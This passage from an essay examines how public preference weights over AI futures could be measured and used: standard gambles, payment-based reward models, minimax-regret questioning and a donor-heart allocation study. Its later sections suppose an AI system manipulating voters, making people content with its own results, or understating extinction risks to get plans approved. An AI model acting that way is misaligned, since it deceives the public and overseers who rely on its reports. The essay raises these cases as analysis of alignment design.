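A few unusual respondents could also cause a large error. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that some people's choices between living and dying break the model's assumptions, which can misplace the zero. Suppose 8% of people always choose extinction over company control and everyone else never does. About that share told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good. The formula turns this 92% majority into a gap of only 2.4, and the weight of company control falls from 0.80 to 0.38. The public would then appear to accept a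 62% risk of extinction to escape company control, although most people would accept only 20%.

### What stated payments add

Whitfill and Slocum use an example with two prompts to prove that comparisons cannot always identify the best model. Suppose two models differ only in that one responds better to the first prompt and the other responds better to the second. Two developers agree about which responses are better, so their comparison data are identical. But one developer cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models. Any training method that uses only the comparison data must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two sets of data remain identical.

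These trade-offs occur in real training. In one run of direct preference optimisation that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the model improved overall but ended up worse than it started on 27% of the test prompts.

Their alternative uses the amounts that raters say they would pay. If a rater would pay $w_i$ to get response $y'_i$ instead of $y_i$, the reward model looks for rewards whose differences match the payments as closely as possible:

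$$\min_r \sum_i \big( r(x_i, y'_i) - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i \big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt. All the payments came from five raters. On held-out pairs, a model trained on payments predicted payments with 56% lower squared error than one trained on comparisons. This shows that the payments contain information the comparisons lack, though a model trained on payments should predict payments better anyway.

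Another experiment is more convincing. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could judge each model as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the model that the rater preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for training on comparisons. Comparisons are therefore often good enough. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, however, payments gave the right answer 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. (Ties counted as right for both.)

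The payments were hypothetical, and people may name a different amount when the money is real. The method also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same however many pounds a person has. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation. This gives everyone a similar spread of answers, even if some raters care more than others.

They suggest choices between lotteries, which include the standard gamble, as another way to collect such data. In the formula above, $w_i$ could be the difference between two gamble weights, such as the 0.15 between F and company control. Developers would need to change only the numbers in the data, not the kind of training.

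### Asking only the questions that matter

AI researchers were already using standard gambles in 2000, though to advise one person at a time. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, designed a program to help pregnant women decide whether to have a prenatal test that can detect Down's syndrome but carries a risk of miscarriage. The model had 108 possible outcomes, and finding an indifference point for each would have taken hours.

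The program instead begins with the spread of weights among earlier patients. It works out which yes-or-no gamble would most improve its advice, asks about it, updates its estimate of the woman's weights and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from imperfect advice is small enough. In tests on the recorded weights of 51 women, it needed 2 to 4 questions on average, or 6 to 9 with a stricter stopping rule. Most questions were also far from the woman's indifference point, and people find such questions easiest to answer.

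If there are no earlier patients to learn from, a program can use minimax regret, as Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, propose. Let $C$ be the set of all weights that fit the person's answers so far. The maximum regret of a plan $d$ is the most that the person could lose by choosing it instead of the best plan for them:

$$MR(d) = \max_{u \in C} \Big[ \max_{d'} EU(d', u) - EU(d, u) \Big]$$

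The program recommends the plan with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is still too large, it asks another question.

Take the earlier choice between plan X (97% future A, 3% extinction) and plan Y (90% best future, 10% extinction). Suppose we know only that a person's weight for A is between 0.80 and 1. Plan X then scores between 0.776 and 0.97, and plan Y scores 0.90. X could score up to 0.124 less than Y, while Y could score up to 0.07 less than X, so the program would recommend Y for now. It can reduce this possible shortfall, called regret, by asking whether the person would accept some risk of extinction to swap A for the best future.

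| Risk of extinction in the question | Remaining regret if the person accepts | Remaining regret if the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.027 |
| 7.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0 |

The program should ask whether the person would accept a 7.2% risk, since either answer determines which plan to choose. Someone who refuses that risk should get plan X, whether their true limit is 5% or one in a million. A question about F would not help, because neither plan leads to it.

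This approach can also handle much larger problems. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) tested it on a car rental problem with 26 features and about 61 billion possible combinations. Fewer than 40 questions cut the regret from 0.30 to 0.05. Most questions covered only a few features, since people struggle to compare options that differ in more than five or six.

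The users in that test were simulated, however, and Braziunas and Boutilier left framing effects for later work. In the Norwegian time trade-off experiment, the first offer alone shifted people's answers considerably. A program that asks a single question about a 7.2% risk could not detect such a shift. The answer would also help little if the government later considered a plan Z. Short interviews therefore can't replace a full valuation survey, but the survey could provide the program's starting estimate of people's weights.

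### Allocating donor hearts

The closest working example to an AI system built on public weights concerns organ transplants in the United States. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy for deciding which patient gets each donor heart. Earlier studies asked people which of two patients should get priority. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses the means with the ends, so they asked about results for the whole system. Each question compared two sets of results, such as a waiting list on which 53.5% of patients survive the first year and one on which 67.4% do.

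Chatbot training resembles the older studies because raters judge single responses. A survey on AI futures would ask about overall results, as the heart study did.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering an average of about 40 questions each. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to six outcomes and averaged the weights. They then trained a neural network on records from January to March 2019 to allocate hearts in the way that would score highest under these averaged weights, and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year.

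| Result | Weight | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
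| Distance each heart travels | 0.04 | 610 miles | 731 miles |

The new policy reached 0.95 of the score that a planner with perfect knowledge of the future could have achieved, compared with 0.66 for current policy. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years reached 0.92, so the full set of weights added only 0.03. The score is also calculated from the same weights used to train the network, so it shows that the network follows the weights, but nobody asked the respondents whether they liked the resulting policy.

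There is some evidence that the weights are reasonable. After the main survey, each participant answered ten more questions, and their own weights predicted 76% of the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues also gave language models written explanations from 13 participants. The best model predicted 79% of these participants' answers, while the simple weights predicted 82%.

The study had no gambles, so its weights can't show how much risk people would take to improve the system. It also treated the six results as separate and added them up, which may be a poor model for AI futures if losing control makes other losses worse.

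### Where the weights could enter

The most ambitious use of the weights would be as a reward. An AI system would choose the plan with the highest expected utility, using the weights as the utilities of the futures. This would achieve little in ordinary chatbot training, because a recipe or a spelling correction has no measurable effect on which future we get. It would suit a system that drafts national policy or decides which AI research to pursue.

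Developers could also use the weights to test a model without training on them. They would describe plans like X and Y to the model and compare its recommendations with those that respondents' weights imply. If the model recommended Y when most respondents' weights favoured X, its developers would have reason to investigate. Agreement would show that the model can predict what the public wants, but not that it would act accordingly when it had real power.

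A regulator could use the weights more cautiously, as a limit on risk, by rejecting any plan with a greater risk of extinction than two-thirds of the public would accept. The limit must depend on the plan's benefit, because people accept more risk for a larger benefit. The person from earlier sections would accept a 5% risk to swap F for the best future, but about 16% to swap company control for F. The limit must also cover all plans together, since twenty plans with a 1% risk of extinction each have a combined risk of about 18%. Someone independent should estimate the risks, because an AI system trained to get its plans approved could learn to underestimate them.

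### Optimising beyond what people were asked

A system that uses the weights as a reward will look for the plan with the highest score, which may lead to a future that the survey didn't cover. On the trial list, the best level of living standards is five times today's income. Suppose the survey finds that going from today's income to five times as much raises a future's weight by 0.05, or 0.0125 for each extra multiple of today's income. If the system extends this in a straight line, a future with fifty times today's income gets a weight of about 1.56. A plan with a 70% chance of that future and a 30% chance of extinction then scores 1.09, which is higher than the score for a certainty of the best future on the list, even though no respondent's answers support such a gamble.

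Capping every weight at 1 would prevent this mistake, but the system could still neglect things that the list leaves out. In the heart study, travel distance had the smallest weight, and the new policy made it worse while improving everything else. The weights allowed this trade-off, since respondents had seen distances in every question. If the survey had left distance out, nothing in the weights would have limited it. The trial list does not include work, friendship or the natural world, so a system that maximised its five dimensions could sacrifice any of these for a tiny gain in income.

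The wording of the levels leaves similar gaps. At the best level of control, elected governments make the major decisions. An AI system could satisfy this description while manipulating voters so thoroughly that elections meant little. If researchers repeated the survey every few years, the system could also raise its score by making people content with whatever it had done.

Even if the list were perfect, a system that searched through many plans would tend to choose one that errors in the weights made look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 plans are all really worth 0.90, but their estimated scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will typically be about 0.965, and the system will choose that plan because of its error. The more plans the system compares, the larger this error is likely to be.

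Minimax regret offers some protection because it keeps a range for each weight instead of a single estimate. A system could assign a very wide range to any future the survey did not cover, and ask people about that future before choosing a plan that leads to it. This works only if the system can detect that the survey did not cover the future, which is hardest when it involves a feature that nobody thought to list.

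### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers think that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, however well we measure them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the dominant approach "preferentist". This approach assumes that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone it serves. A system that used public weights over AI futures as its reward would depend on most of these assumptions.

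Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, which a utility function leaves out. For example, two people may both give company control a weight of 0.80, one because they expect the companies to govern badly and the other because nobody elected them. The weight doesn't show that the first person should change their answer if the companies turn out to govern well, while the second should not.

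They also argue that some values may have no common measure. A person may be unable to say how much prosperity would make up for losing self-government, even after careful thought, but a standard gamble would still push them to name a number. Expected utility theory also does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so a survey based on it would count a wish to see a minority oppressed like any other preference.

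Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone affected would negotiate and agree on the standards. There would be many systems with different standards, and none would try to maximise the preferences of humanity as a whole.

One reply is that some decisions require a trade-off. A government that chooses plan X over plan Y acts as if future A were worth more than about 0.928, even if it has never seen a survey. It seems better to know what the public thinks than to leave that number to chance. This reply supports using the weights as advice, but it doesn't show that people have a precise weight for A, or that an AI system should maximise it.

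Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn a reward for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Allocating hearts looks like such a task. Choosing humanity's future is much too broad, but a single decision within it, such as whether to delay one AI system by five years, might qualify.

The objection that people build their preferences also has a partial answer. Devlin and colleagues accept that people do this and conclude that a survey should help them. Their interviewers showed respondents charts of their own ratings, discussed conflicts with earlier answers and encouraged them to change their minds. A survey about AI futures could do the same and record people's reasons beside their weights, so that researchers would know which answers to revisit when circumstances change.

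Standards for each role would need some numbers too. If the standard for AI developers forbids exposing the public to unacceptable risk, the negotiators have to decide how much risk is unacceptable. Survey weights could inform that negotiation without becoming the goal of any AI system.

For people who can't compare two values exactly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that give each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single one. An interviewer could let people answer with a range too. For example, someone might be sure they would accept a 5% risk of extinction to escape future A, sure they would refuse a 10% risk, and unsure about anything in between. Their weight for A is then between 0.90 and 0.95. Plan X scores between 0.87 and 0.92 for them and plan Y scores 0.90, so neither plan is clearly better for them. An AI system acting for this person should hand the decision back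 to them.
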